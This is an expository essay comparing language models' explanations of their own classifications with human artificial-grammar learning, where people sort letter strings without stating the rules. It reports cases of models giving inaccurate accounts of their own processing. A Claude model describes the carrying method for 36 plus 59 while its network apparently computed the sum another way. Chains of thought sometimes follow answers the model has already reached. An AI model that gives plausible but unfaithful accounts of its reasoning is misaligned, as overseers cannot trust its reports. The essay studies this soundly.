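# Do language models' explanations of their classifications reflect the knowledge they use? A comparison with human artificial-grammar learning

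## The question and the terms it needs

Psychologists have used artificial-grammar learning as a laboratory task since the 1960s. People memorise strings of letters such as MTTVT and VXVRX, and only afterwards learn that a set of rules, the artificial grammar, generated them all. They then sort new strings into those that follow the rules and those that do not. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, put typical performance at about 65% correct, where guessing would give 50%, and the people who manage this usually cannot state the rules. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also sort things well. Unlike the people in these experiments, a model readily gives a reason when asked why it put an item where it did. The reason often sounds good, but it may have nothing to do with the knowledge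 the model used. How much evidence does a model's explanation give about how it reached its answer?

### Four things that are easy to run together

Suppose a greengrocer wants her apprentice to pick out sweet melons. She measures the sugar in each training melon, marks the melon sweet if the reading passes a certain number, and never tells the apprentice how she decides. After a few hundred melons, he sorts new ones well. He says he taps them and listens for a hollow sound. But he sorts just as well wearing earplugs, and his sorting falls to chance when she covers the yellow patch where each melon lay on the soil.

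The sugar reading stands for the experimenter's rule, which the task's designer used to label the items. The yellow patch stands for the knowledge used, which is whatever information produces the learner's decisions. The two piles of melons stand for the classifications, and the hollow sound stands for the stated reason.

Any two of these can differ. The patch only tends to go with sugar, so some melons with a good yellow patch end up in the sweet pile but taste bland. The hollow sound differs from both the sugar reading and the patch, and a colleague who really did sort by sound would build different piles. You also can't tell from the piles what knowledge was used to sort them, because another apprentice might build the same piles by smell, and this one, when tired, will sometimes put a melon in the wrong crate.

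Sorting well therefore does not show that a learner has found the experimenter's rule. Nor should a learner's stated reason be judged by whether it matches that rule. If the apprentice had said "I go by the yellow patch", the greengrocer might have marked him wrong because sweetness depends on sugar, even though he had described his method accurately. If he had read about sugar in a book and said "I go by the sugar", he would have stated her rule but misreported his own method.

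Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, measured these things separately in a language model. They invented characters and gave each one numerical preferences over five attributes of a type of object, such as how much Gregor Samsa minds a washing machine's noise or price. They trained a model on the choices those preferences imply, without stating the preferences. Then they compared three sets of numbers: the preferences they had built in, the preferences that best fitted the model's choices, and the preferences the model reported when asked in a separate conversation. At one point in training, the built-in and fitted preferences correlated at 0.82, but the fitted and reported ones correlated at only about 0.25, so the model chose much as intended but described its choices badly. Later in training the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although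 nobody had trained the model to report its preferences.

The fitted preferences summarize the choices, but a network could make the same choices without computing those five numbers. Atkinson and colleagues therefore also asked whether the report and the choices share an internal cause, and looked for one inside the network.

### How a language model sorts, and what it can say about it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a language model as a neural network made of layers of connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which training adjusts when the model makes mistakes on its examples.

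A user gives the finished model a text, called the prompt. One run of the network over that text, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The software picks a piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again. To have the model sort letter strings, a researcher can write a prompt that ends with a string and asks whether it follows the rules. The next word is then the model's classification. If the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.2, that word will usually be "yes".

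A model can learn a classification task through in-context learning, where the prompt contains labelled examples, such as twenty strings each marked yes or no, followed by a new string to classify. The model's weights don't change, and the examples are still in the prompt when it answers and when it explains its answer. In fine-tuning, the researcher trains the model further on the labelled examples, which changes its weights. The prompt then need not contain any examples, and what the model learned from them is stored in its weights rather than as sentences.

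The statements a model can make about its sorting come in three kinds, which differ in when the model writes them and in how much they cover. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. An after-the-fact explanation is text about an answer it has already given. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the difference as formulas, which in words come to this:

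After-the-fact explanation: answer ~ p(answer | input), then explanation ~ p(explanation | input, answer)

Chain of thought: reasoning ~ p(reasoning | input), then answer ~ p(answer | input, reasoning)

The sign ~ means that the model samples the text on the left from the probabilities on the right, and the upright bar means "given". An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. It can only describe, correctly or not, how the model reached the answer. The model writes the explanation in further forward passes, and as Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?*, nothing guarantees that those passes access whatever produced the answer.

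A chain of thought is better placed to reflect the knowledge a model uses, because it is part of the input from which the model produces its answer. The answer can therefore depend on the chain, though it doesn't have to. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that the model has in effect reached before the chain begins. Models sometimes give the correct answer with the chain removed, which hints at pre-commitment but doesn't prove it, since a model that can do without a chain might still use one when it has it.

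The remaining kind of statement is the model's general description of the rule it follows, without reference to any one item. An example is "A string follows the rules if it begins with M or V." Every grammatical string (every string the grammar can generate) in the set that Dienes and his colleagues used begins with M or V, but so do many ungrammatical strings, such as MTRV. A general statement also applies to strings the model has not yet been shown, so it is easier to prove wrong.

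It also raises a problem that Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) describe in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. A finite set of examples fits any number of rules, and a respondent can produce words that sound like the right rule without being able to apply it to new examples. In their method, one model labels texts according to an instruction, and another model sees only the labelled texts and writes down the instruction it infers. The score depends on how closely the labels produced by the two instructions agree on new texts, not on how similar their wording is.

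### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, a distinction most later work relies on. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision.

In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the total and one that works out its last digit, which combine to give 95. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is correct arithmetic, but the network does not appear to have used it. Some doubt remains because the tracing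 method captures only a fraction of the computation. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to learn its own way of doing them.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone able to do so would already understand how the model decides and would not need the explanation. Human judges measure plausibility instead. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words behind each of its answers, but in fact highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking highlights and distrusting the silly ones, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

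They also urge researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is much shorter than the process it describes, so it has to leave something out. Researchers who look for a single counterexample will therefore nearly always find one, and will learn little from it. It is more useful to know how faithful a model's explanations are on a given task or type of input. Even that is hard to measure because, as Sun stresses, nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every measure of faithfulness is indirect and rests on assumptions.

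### What makes a statement evidence

Call the candidate reason R. R might be "the string begins with M", or a hint that somebody slipped into the question. The model says that R drove its decision. That statement supports R to the extent that the model is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false:

P(says R | R drove the decision) ÷ P(says R | R did not drive the decision)

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. *Likelihood ratio*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates it with a murder. If Professor Plum would have used a knife with probability 25% and Mrs White with probability 5%, then finding that the victim was knifed favours Plum over White by a factor of 5. Some legal theorists weigh the evidence at real trials with the same mathematics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes. It is relevant here because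 a model's account of itself is a kind of testimony. Multiplying the odds that seemed right before the statement by the ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that R drove 100 of 200 decisions and something else drove the other 100, so the odds start even. The model's explanations cite R in 80% of the cases where R was the cause and in 60% of the cases where it was not. That makes 140 citations of R, of which 80 are correct. The ratio of the two rates is 1.33, and a citation raises the probability that R was the cause only from 50% to 57%. If the first rate stays at 80% but the second falls to 10%, there are 90 citations, of which 80 are correct. The ratio is then 8, and a citation raises the probability to 89%. All of the improvement comes from fewer false citations of R.

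The starting odds also matter. If R drives only one decision in ten, the same ratio of 8 raises the probability to only 47%.

Fluency is not part of the ratio. If a model learns to write more persuasive explanations, but writes them equally well whether or not they are true, its readers have no more evidence than before.

A model's explanations can also be informative even if they rarely mention the actual cause. Suppose they mention R in 5% of the cases where R was the cause and in 0.5% of the others. A mention is then 10 times as likely when R was the cause, so it should be taken seriously as evidence. The absence of a mention is almost uninformative, because it lowers the probability that R was the cause only from 50% to 49%.

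To calculate the two rates, a researcher has to know whether R drove the decision in each case. The usual method is to change the input and see whether the decision changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Suppose a model answers that Jordan did it to be helpful, but when the word "secretly" is inserted, it answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. The inserted word changed the answer, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it.

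Over many such pairs, each inserted word either changed the answer or did not, and the explanation either mentions it or does not. The share of mentions among the words that changed the answer gives the top of the ratio. The share of mentions among the words that changed nothing gives the bottom. Cheah and colleagues point out that some well-known tests look only at the words that changed the answer. A model that mentioned every inserted word would get full marks on such a test, and its ratio would be exactly 1. (The method is a little rough at the other end, since a word can shift the model's probabilities without tipping the answer over.)

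The denominator of the ratio also depends on which other causes the experiment allows for. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which a researcher tampered with a model's internal activity on some trials, left it alone on the rest, and asked the model to tell which was which. A correct "yes" could mean that the model had detected the tampering, but it could equally mean that the model had detected something unusual, whatever the cause. The tampered trials were also the only unusual ones, so even a perfect score could not distinguish these explanations. Distinguishing them requires trials on which something is unusual but nobody has tampered.

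### Consciousness

Much of the human literature is about whether people's knowledge of an artificial grammar is conscious. The survey *Unconscious knowledge*, for instance, quotes an experiment in which people classified 65% of strings correctly when they said they were literally guessing. The experimenters concluded that these people did not know that they knew. This finding concerns awareness, which is separate from the accuracy of a report. Researchers can study accuracy without taking a view on whether machines are conscious.

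Even for people, it has proved hard to tell whether they are aware of what they know. Dienes and colleagues noted that researchers had used the same kind of classification test to measure implicit knowledge in one task and explicit knowledge in another, and they saw no way to deduce which it measured. They proposed to find out by experiment which tasks can elicit a learner's knowledge. The same approach can be used with a language model.

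## People learn to sort letter strings without stating the rule

### A small grammar

The artificial grammars in these experiments are usually diagrams of numbered states joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. The table below shows a small one like those the psychologist Arthur Reber used in the 1960s. A string starts in state 1. Each letter leads to another state, or back to the same one, until an S ends the string.

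| State | One permitted letter | The other permitted letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T, go to 2 | V, go to 3 |
| 2 | P, stay in 2 | T, go to 4 |
| 3 | X, stay in 3 | V, go to 5 |
| 4 | X, go to 3 | S, end |
| 5 | P, go to 4 | S, end |

The grammar produces TPTS by moving from state 1 to state 2 with T, staying there with P, moving to state 4 with T, and finishing with S. VXVS follows the other route, through states 3 and 5. The loops at states 2 and 3 allow longer strings such as TPPTS and VXXXVS, and the X that leads from state 4 to state 3 connects the two routes, as in TTXVPS.

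TPTPS looks similar but is ungrammatical. P can follow the first T, which leads to state 2, but it can't follow the second T, which leads to state 4. So the previous letter doesn't always determine which letters can come next.

The grammar's five letters can form 488,250 strings of three to eight letters, but only 43 of those are grammatical. The experimenter's rule is the whole table, with its ten permitted moves. Every grammatical string ends in S, but noticing this is not enough to identify them, because the ungrammatical string XXPS also ends in S.

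### Reber's 1967 experiment

*Implicit Learning*, by Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues, traces the experiment to a chance meeting in the early 1960s between the psychologist George Miller and Arthur Reber, then a graduate student. Miller had been working with the linguist Noam Chomsky on formal grammars as models of how people produce and understand language. These grammars looked so complex that it was hard to see how a child could learn one. One possible explanation was that children are born with much of what they need. Another way to approach the problem was to test how well people could learn a much smaller grammar in the laboratory.

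Linguists held that children learn from correct sentences alone, and Reber gave his participants only grammatical strings. *Learnable Artificial Grammar Rules Are Only Learned Explicitly* (Johnson, 2006) contrasts this with earlier research on how people learn categories. In the experiments of Bruner, Goodnow and Austin (1956), people knew there was a concept to find, such as "red circles". They saw examples and non-examples, and the experimenter told them which was which. Most could state the concept at the end.

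Reber (1967), in *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars*, asked one group to memorise grammatical strings and another to memorise random ones. The group with the grammatical strings learned faster. In a second experiment, everyone memorised grammatical strings, still without knowing that there was a grammar. Reber then told them that the strings had followed a set of rules, showed them new strings, half of them grammatical, and asked which ones followed the same rules. He gave no feedback on their answers. They judged 78.9% of the strings correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but could not state any rule.

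A simple model helps in reading such percentages. Suppose a person knows the answer for a share k of the strings and tosses a coin for the rest:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ 2

k is about 58% for an accuracy of 78.9%, but only 30% for the 65% that Dienes and colleagues gave as typical of this research. Real learners surely don't divide strings so neatly into known and unknown, but they can score well above chance while still guessing a lot.

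Reber did not test untrained people, so his result alone can't rule out the possibility that the ungrammatical strings simply looked odd. Later experimenters did, and found that untrained people usually score at about chance.

Perruchet (2008) writes in *Implicit Learning*, a survey of the field, that a vast number of later experiments have confirmed the basic finding in many variants.

The size of the effect varies, though, which affects what we can conclude when people don't state a rule. In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge after Limited Exposure to Artificial Grammars*, Lavrova and Scolari (2025) gave 64 students very little training. They told the students that they would see messages in the language of an alien called Lumi, and had them retype 50 strings that stayed on the screen. The students then judged 50 new strings, half of them grammatical, and got 54% right. If they knew some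 answers and tossed a coin for the rest, that score amounts to knowing four of the 50. When asked for any rules they had noticed, some students mentioned particular letters, but nobody described a meaningful pattern. They may have learned too little to have much to describe.

The students also chose one of four bases for their answers: a guess, intuition, memory or knowledge of the rule. Eight of the 64 chose knowledge of the rule. They were right 55% of the time, about the same as the students who said they had guessed (53%). None of the eight could state the rule, which suggests that people, too, can say they used a rule without knowing it.

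### Why Reber thought the knowledge abstract and out of reach

Reber concluded that his participants had learned the structure of the grammar itself. The test strings were new, so participants could not have sorted them just by looking for exact matches in memory. For example, someone who had memorised TPTS and VXVS would have no stored copy of TPPTS. Reber proposed that, while memorising the original strings, participants had formed a representation that mirrored the grammar, and that they applied it to the new ones.

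Reber gave another argument for calling this representation abstract in *Transfer of Syntactic Structure in Synthetic Languages* (1969). He again had people memorise grammatical strings. Then, without warning, he gave some people the same letters arranged by a new grammar and others new letters arranged by the same grammar. In terms of the small grammar above, replacing T with M, P with R and S with H turns TPTS into MRMH and TPPTS into MRRMH. Someone who had learned only facts about T, P and S could not apply them to the new strings. Reber found that new rules made memorising harder, while new letters did not. He inferred that people had learned how the strings were put together, whatever the letters.

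Other researchers have replicated the letter-change result many times, including in sorting tests, though people usually score somewhat lower with new letters. Knowlton and Squire (1996), in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition of Both Abstract and Exemplar-Specific Information*, tested people on four grammars, two with the letters they had studied and two with different ones. On one pair of grammars, healthy participants scored 65.5% with the same letters and 60.7% with new ones. On the other pair, they scored 59.9% and 56.1%. So they could apply only part of what they had learned to new letters. Psychologists still disagree about what that part consists of.

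Reber also concluded that people could not access this knowledge to report it. His participants evidently had some knowledge, because they could sort the strings, but when he asked them for the rules they could not state any. People who work out a puzzle can normally give the solution, but his participants thought they were taking part in a memory experiment and had not been trying to solve anything.

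In *Implicit Learning and Tacit Knowledge* (1989), a review of two decades of this work, Reber claimed more cautiously that people can report some of what they have learned but always know more than they can tell. This is easier to defend than the claim that they can report nothing, but harder to test, because researchers must compare how much knowledge people use to sort the strings with how much they report.

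### Telling people to look for rules

In *Implicit Learning of Synthetic Languages*, Reber (1976) had two groups memorise the same strings, but told one group that the strings had a structure and encouraged them to look for it. That group took longer to memorise the strings, sorted new ones less accurately, and seemed to have come up with rules that did not belong to the grammar. If people sorted with rules they had consciously worked out, being told to look for rules should have helped. Reber took the result to mean that the learning happens without deliberate effort, and that effort can interfere with it.

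Later results are mixed. When Reber, Kassin and colleagues (1980) arranged the strings on the page to make their structure easy to see, people who looked for rules did better than people who did not. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) compared the two kinds of instruction and found no difference in sorting. Johnstone and Shanks (2001) found the opposite of Reber's earlier result, but they used another kind of grammar, in which each letter in the first half of a string determines the letter at the matching place in the second half. People who had only memorised strings sorted at chance, while people who had tested hypotheses about the rule were nearly perfect.

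Looking for a rule probably helps only if people can find it in the time available. Johnson complains that nobody had checked whether they could do so for the usual grammars. In her pilot studies, people saw both kinds of string and were told whether their answers were right, yet they could master only very simple rules in a session of up to 45 minutes. In the experiments that followed, the people who sorted well could also state the rule. By contrast, people looking for a table of ten moves may well settle on a wrong rule and start sorting by it, which would explain Reber's 1976 result.

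The instructions can therefore change what people learn as well as how well they sort. Findings about what memorisers can report may not apply to people who tested hypotheses, because hypothesis-testers have at least put some candidate rules into words.

### People with amnesia

Healthy people who memorise strings will consciously remember some of them, and an experimenter can't remove that memory to show that it plays no part in sorting. Paul Reber and colleagues describe how research on brain damage offered a way around this problem. In 1957 Scoville and Milner reported the case of H. M., who could hardly form new conscious memories after surgeons removed tissue from both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Later tests showed that he could still improve at some tasks, such as tracing a shape seen in a mirror. Psychologists came to distinguish declarative memory, the memory for facts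 and events that people can generally recall and describe, from forms of learning that survive such damage.

In *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia*, Knowlton, Ramus and Squire (1992) found that 13 people with amnesia, which impairs declarative memory, sorted new strings as well as 14 people with normal memory. The patients were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. They were also worse at sorting when the experimenters told everyone to compare each new string with the studied ones. This last result suggests that poor memory does impair sorting when people sort by consciously remembering, and therefore that they normally sort in some other way.

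The argument still left open the possibility that people might forget whole strings but remember pieces of them, and that those pieces could be enough to sort strings. Knowlton and Squire tested this possibility in 1996 with 11 patients whose memory was very poor. After a delay, the patients recalled on average none of the 21 parts of a short prose passage, while the comparison group recalled about five.

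Everyone saw 23 grammatical strings for three seconds each, tried to write each one down from memory, and then repeated the whole set. Five minutes later the experimenters told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to judge 32 new strings by "gut feeling". The patients accepted 62.5% of the grammatical strings and 43.8% of the ungrammatical ones. The 18 people in the comparison group accepted 63.5% and 41.5%. The patients therefore classified about 59% of the strings correctly, and the comparison group about 61%.

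At least five months later, nine of the patients returned for a test of their memory for letter groups. They studied a set of strings in the same way and then saw groups of two or three letters, half of which had occurred in the strings. The patients recognised 57.7% correctly, and 12 new people with normal memory recognised 67.4%. Knowlton and Squire concluded that conscious memory of letter groups is a by-product that healthy people have but do not need for sorting.

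The evidence for both halves of this result is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The patients scored poorly on the letter groups but probably weren't purely guessing, since their score fell only just short of being significantly above chance. And a comparison of 11 patients with 18 other people could easily miss a moderate difference in sorting. Channon, Shanks and colleagues did find a difference in *Is implicit learning spared in amnesia?* (2002). Familiar letter pairs influenced their patients' judgments less than those of healthy people, and neither group showed any sign of having learned the abstract rule.

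A split between sorting and recognising could arise from a single store of knowledge, so it doesn't prove that the brain has two. A faint memory of the strings might be enough to judge whether a new string is of the same general kind, but too faint to judge whether one has seen a particular string before. Healthy people show a similar split when the experimenter gives them less time to study each string.

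The amnesia studies bear only indirectly on what people can say. Recognising a string takes only a yes or no answer, which is much easier than describing a rule, and a person could fail at either task and manage the other. The studies do make it likely that much of the sorting needs little of the kind of memory people normally use to talk about what they have learned.

That is also a reason to be cautious about healthy people's explanations. Suppose someone accepts VXXVS and explains, "I remember a lot of strings with VX in them." The memory may be accurate. But if people who lack such memories sort about as well, this person might have accepted the string without it, and the explanation may describe something they had in mind that didn't affect the decision.

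### The argument as premises

Reber's case for knowledge that people use but cannot report comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People sort new strings better than chance.
2. They do so by using the experimenter's rule.
3. They cannot state that rule.
4. If they could state it, the experimenter's questions would have brought it out.

Therefore, people sort with knowledge that they cannot report.

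There is very good evidence that people sort letter strings better than chance, at least after the usual amount of training. Experimenters also observe that people do not state the rules when asked, but concluding that they cannot requires assuming that the questions would have elicited any rules they were able to state.

The premise that people use the experimenter's rule matters just as much. Without it, people may fail to state the rule because they aren't using it. Reber later loosened this premise. He came to think that people's knowledge is better described as an ordered set of letter pairs and longer fragments than as a formal diagram of states.

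Critics have mostly left the sorting scores unchallenged but have disputed two assumptions. One is that people use the experimenter's rule, since recognizing familiar letter pairs might be enough to sort the strings. The other is that the questioning would have brought out whatever people could state, since what people report depends on how they are asked.

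## Learners may sort by familiar letter pairs and not by the rule

### One changed letter

Changing one letter of the grammatical string TPTS can give TXTS or TPPS. Both are ungrammatical, but TXTS is much easier to catch. It contains the letter pair XT, which never occurs in the small grammar's strings, so anyone who has noticed which letters follow which can reject it. The pairs in TPPS (TP, PP and PS) all occur in grammatical strings (VVPS, for example, ends in PS), so someone who knows the pairs but not the grammar will accept it. TPPS breaks the rules only because the two P's stay in state 2, where a string can't end.

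Such a person's score depends on which ungrammatical strings the experimenter chooses. Suppose a test has 25 grammatical strings and 25 ungrammatical ones. If 20 of the ungrammatical strings contain a forbidden pair, as TXTS does, and the other five contain only permitted pairs, as TPPS does, a person who knows every permitted pair and nothing else gets 45 of the 50 right, or 90%. If all 25 ungrammatical strings are like TPPS, the same person gets only the 25 grammatical strings right, which is chance.

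Strings like TPPS are also rare. Of the 488,250 possible strings of three to eight letters, only 752 begin with a permitted letter, end in S and contain no forbidden pair. Just 43 of those are grammatical, so the pairs describe the grammar poorly. But an experimenter who picked ungrammatical strings at random would pick one of the other 709 only about once in 700 tries, so someone sorting by pairs would look almost perfect.

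Experimenters choose their test strings more carefully than that. Even so, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, found that a person who knew just the permitted letter pairs and first letters would misjudge only one string, VRRRM, in a typical 50-string test. That person could score 98% without knowing the grammar.

### Studying pairs instead of strings

Perruchet and Pacteau ran three experiments with 264 first-year psychology students, using a grammar with the letters M, R, T, V and X. In the first, 59 students, about half of whom were told to look for rules, spent ten minutes studying 20 grammatical strings. Another 30 students instead studied a list of 51 separate letter pairs, with each pair about as common as it was in the strings. Before the test, the experimenters told these 30 that half the new strings were made up entirely of pairs from the list.

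Of the students who had studied strings, those who memorised them got 63.3% right and those who looked for rules got 60.2%. The students who had studied pairs got 57.2%. They did worse because of strings that began with a forbidden letter, which nobody could learn to spot from a list of separate pairs. Without those strings, the students who had studied strings scored 59.3% and those who had studied pairs scored 61.0%, a difference small enough to be chance.

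So students who could not have learned the grammar sorted about as well as students who had seen 20 examples of it. The two groups may still have sorted in different ways, especially since the experimenters had told one group to sort by letter pairs.

The second experiment gives better evidence of what people do after studying whole strings. In it, 56 students studied the grammatical strings, and 61 studied strings of the same letters in random order. The test had 24 grammatical strings, 24 with a forbidden pair (like TXTS) and 24 with a permitted pair in the wrong place (like TPPS). Perruchet and Pacteau scored each student by subtracting the percentage of grammatical strings rejected from the percentage of ungrammatical strings rejected. Guessing gives a score of 0, and a score of 20 is equivalent to 60% correct on an evenly divided test.

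The students who had studied grammatical strings scored 19.6 on strings with a forbidden pair and 7.0 on strings with a misplaced pair. The other students scored about 0 on both. Someone applying a table of permitted moves probably wouldn't have found misplaced pairs so much harder, because both kinds of string contain a move that the table forbids. But 7.0 is reliably above 0, so the first group had learned more than a list of pairs. Much of this extra knowledge seems to have been about how strings begin, since they scored 14.0 when the misplaced pair came first and 5.5 when it came later.

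In the third experiment, 58 students studied the strings and then rated each of the 25 possible pairs from 1 (sure it had not occurred) to 6 (sure it had). Pairs that had occurred averaged 4.4 and the others 3.3. Perruchet and Pacteau used each student's ratings to predict how that student would sort, assuming that people reject any string containing a pair they don't recognise. For the test from the first experiment, without the strings that began with a forbidden letter, the predicted score was 18.9 and the actual score was 17.2. For the forbidden-pair strings in the second experiment, the predicted score was 18.5 and the actual score was 19.6.

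To make these predictions, they had to choose a cutoff rating for counting a pair as "not recognised". Reber objected that they had picked the one that gave the best fit. In their reply, *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1991) said they had chosen it to match how many strings people rejected, which does not guarantee that the number of correct answers will also match. A more serious limitation is that the students who rated the pairs did not sort any strings. The predictions match the averages of other groups, and nobody checked whether people's ratings predicted their own decisions.

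### Longer study and scrambled strings

In *Abstractness of Implicit Grammar Knowledge*, Mathews (1990) accepted these results but doubted that they held generally. He argued that people who study a more complex grammar for longer acquire richer and more abstract knowledge. He called a rule abstract if it matches more than one possible string. For example, "A grammatical string may begin with CVC" is abstract because many strings begin that way.

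Perruchet and Pacteau replied that even after long study, people mainly know pairs and triples of letters and where in a string they can occur. People may learn these because they read an unfamiliar string in pieces and never put the pieces together. The two sides disagree partly about what "abstract" means. On either view, Mathews describes a collection of fragments and their positions, which still falls short of the experimenter's rule.

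Reber had other evidence. He and Lewis (1977) had people study 15 strings from a grammar with the same layout as the small one above, then unscramble the grammar's other 28 strings of up to eight letters. The frequencies of letter pairs in people's solutions correlated at 0.72 with those in the full set of 43 strings, but at only 0.04 with those in the 15 studied strings. Reber concluded that people had learned the structure behind the sample.

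Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau (1992), in *A Reinterpretation of Some Earlier Evidence for Abstractiveness of Implicitly Acquired Knowledge*, traced Reber's result to the scrambled letters. People can write VV often only if the scrambled strings contain many V's. The letters came from the 28 unstudied strings, whose pair frequencies correlated at 0.95 with those of the full set and at 0.23 with those of the studied strings. Anyone who solved every anagram, by any method, would therefore have produced Reber's pattern.

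They then repeated the task with 26 students who studied the 15 strings and 27 who studied only a list of pairs. The string group's solutions correlated at 0.55 with the full set and at 0.18 with the 15 strings. The pair group's solutions showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.46, although these students could not have learned the grammar.

The students who had studied strings solved more anagrams (11%, compared with 2%), so they had learned something useful that the lists of pairs did not contain. They also had much less practice than Reber and Lewis's participants. Perruchet and colleagues acknowledged that they had only removed an argument for abstract knowledge. They said the same of the earlier experiments on pairs, which had shown that knowing pairs would be enough to explain the sorting, but not that people sort that way.

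### Similarity to whole strings

People might also sort without breaking the strings into pieces. Brooks (1978) proposed that they store the strings they study and accept a new string if it resembles a stored one. *An Episodic-Processing Account of Implicit Grammar Learning* (Dorken, 1992) describes the experiment Brooks used to support this idea. People memorised strings from two grammars, each string paired with the name of a city or an animal. The cities and animals were from the New World for one grammar and the Old World for the other, but participants noticed only that some were cities and some were animals.

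Just before the test, Brooks told them about the two worlds, and they sorted new strings into the right groups. They had not known which strings belonged together while studying, so they were probably not working out two separate grammars. They could have compared each new string with one they remembered. For example, MRMRV looks like MRRMRV, so if MRRMRV went with Vancouver, MRMRV probably belongs to the New World too. A second group, for whom Brooks had assigned the names at random, could not tell the grammars apart.

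The table below applies the three ways of sorting to the small grammar. The learner in this example has studied TPTS and seen all the permitted letter pairs, but has studied nothing resembling TTXVPS.

| New string | Sorting by the grammar | Sorting by letter pairs | Sorting by similarity to TPTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TXTS | reject | reject | accept |
| TPPS | reject | accept | accept |
| TTXVPS | accept | accept | reject |

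Vokey and Brooks (1992) tested the idea by varying similarity and grammaticality separately. They called a new string similar if it differed from a studied string by only one letter. Perruchet reports in his survey that people accepted similar strings more often than dissimilar ones, whether or not the strings were grammatical. But they also accepted grammatical strings more often than ungrammatical ones when similarity was equal. Resemblance to a single studied string can't explain this second effect. Vokey and Brooks suggested that people might compare a new string with many remembered strings at once.

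However, strings that differ by one letter usually share most of their letter pairs. In a 1994 experiment, Knowlton and Squire matched the similar and dissimilar strings on how common their letter pairs and triples had been during study. Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, report that the effect of similarity then disappeared. Higham found new evidence for the effect in 1997. Hardly anyone now thinks that similarity to particular strings explains all of people's sorting, but Perruchet concludes that it probably explains part of it.

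### New letters

People can still sort strings when the experimenter replaces all the letters, which is the strongest argument against the letter-pair explanation. Mathews, like Reber, took this as evidence of abstract knowledge.

The effect is small: Redington and Chater put typical scores with new letters at 55% to 60%. Few of these studies included an untrained group for comparison, and untrained people sometimes do almost as well as trained ones. Redington and Chater found five artificial-grammar studies with an untrained group. Those groups scored at chance in three of the studies, but scored 56% and 57% in the other two. Untrained people may learn during the test which strings look unusual. Redington and Chater still judged from the better-controlled experiments that people can probably transfer some knowledge to new letters.

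That knowledge may concern only which letters repeat. A person who remembers TPPTS can see that it shares a pattern with MRRMH, its counterpart in new letters. In both strings, the first letter matches the fourth, the second matches the third, and the fifth appears only once. A person can notice this without knowing the table of moves, but relying on it can lead to mistakes. HRRHM has the same pattern but is ungrammatical because it corresponds to SPPST. Redington and Chater calculated that for one commonly used set of strings, a person could score 58% just by rejecting every string whose first two letters were the same.

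People may also do the abstracting during the test. Perruchet and Pacteau imagine someone who remembers CVCPVV and SCPTVV, is asked to judge DJDMJJ, and notices only then that all three end in a repeated letter. Results from Mathews and his colleagues fit this suggestion, because their participants beat chance with new letters only after some trials with feedback. Redington and Chater built a model that stores only pairs and triples from the studied strings and does all its abstracting at the test. It transferred to new letters better than people do.

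Conscious reasoning during the test can't be the whole explanation. Marcus and colleagues (1999) played seven-month-old infants made-up sentences such as *gatiti*, then new ones with the same structure, such as *wofefe*, or a different one, such as *wofewo*. The infants listened longer to those with the different structure, and they were surely not reasoning about rules. But they needed only to detect that the last two syllables of *gatiti* and *wofefe* are the same. Perruchet, who reviews these studies, argues that adults' performance with new letters likewise requires nothing more complicated than noticing repetitions.

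People usually score lower when the letters are changed. The change should make little difference if they had learned the grammar as a set of rules independent of the letters. Knowlton and Squire still think that people learn some abstract rules as well as fragments, because people can sort strings even when the experimenter has made the simplest letter statistics useless. Critics answer that some subtler statistic may remain, and in at least one case a reanalysis found one. The statistical account is therefore hard to refute, since there is always another statistic to try. Scott and Dienes (2010) list fragments, patterns of repetition and whole strings among the things people have turned out to learn. The evidence for all of these is better than the evidence that people learn the experimenter's rule.

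### Which rule to score a report against

Suppose a participant rejects TXTS and explains, "XT looked wrong." If she sorts by pairs, her explanation is faithful. But an experimenter looking for the grammar's rules would give her little or no credit, because she names only one of the 11 pairs the grammar excludes and describes none of its permitted moves. If she accepts TPPS because all its pairs looked familiar, and says so, her answer is wrong but her explanation is again accurate.

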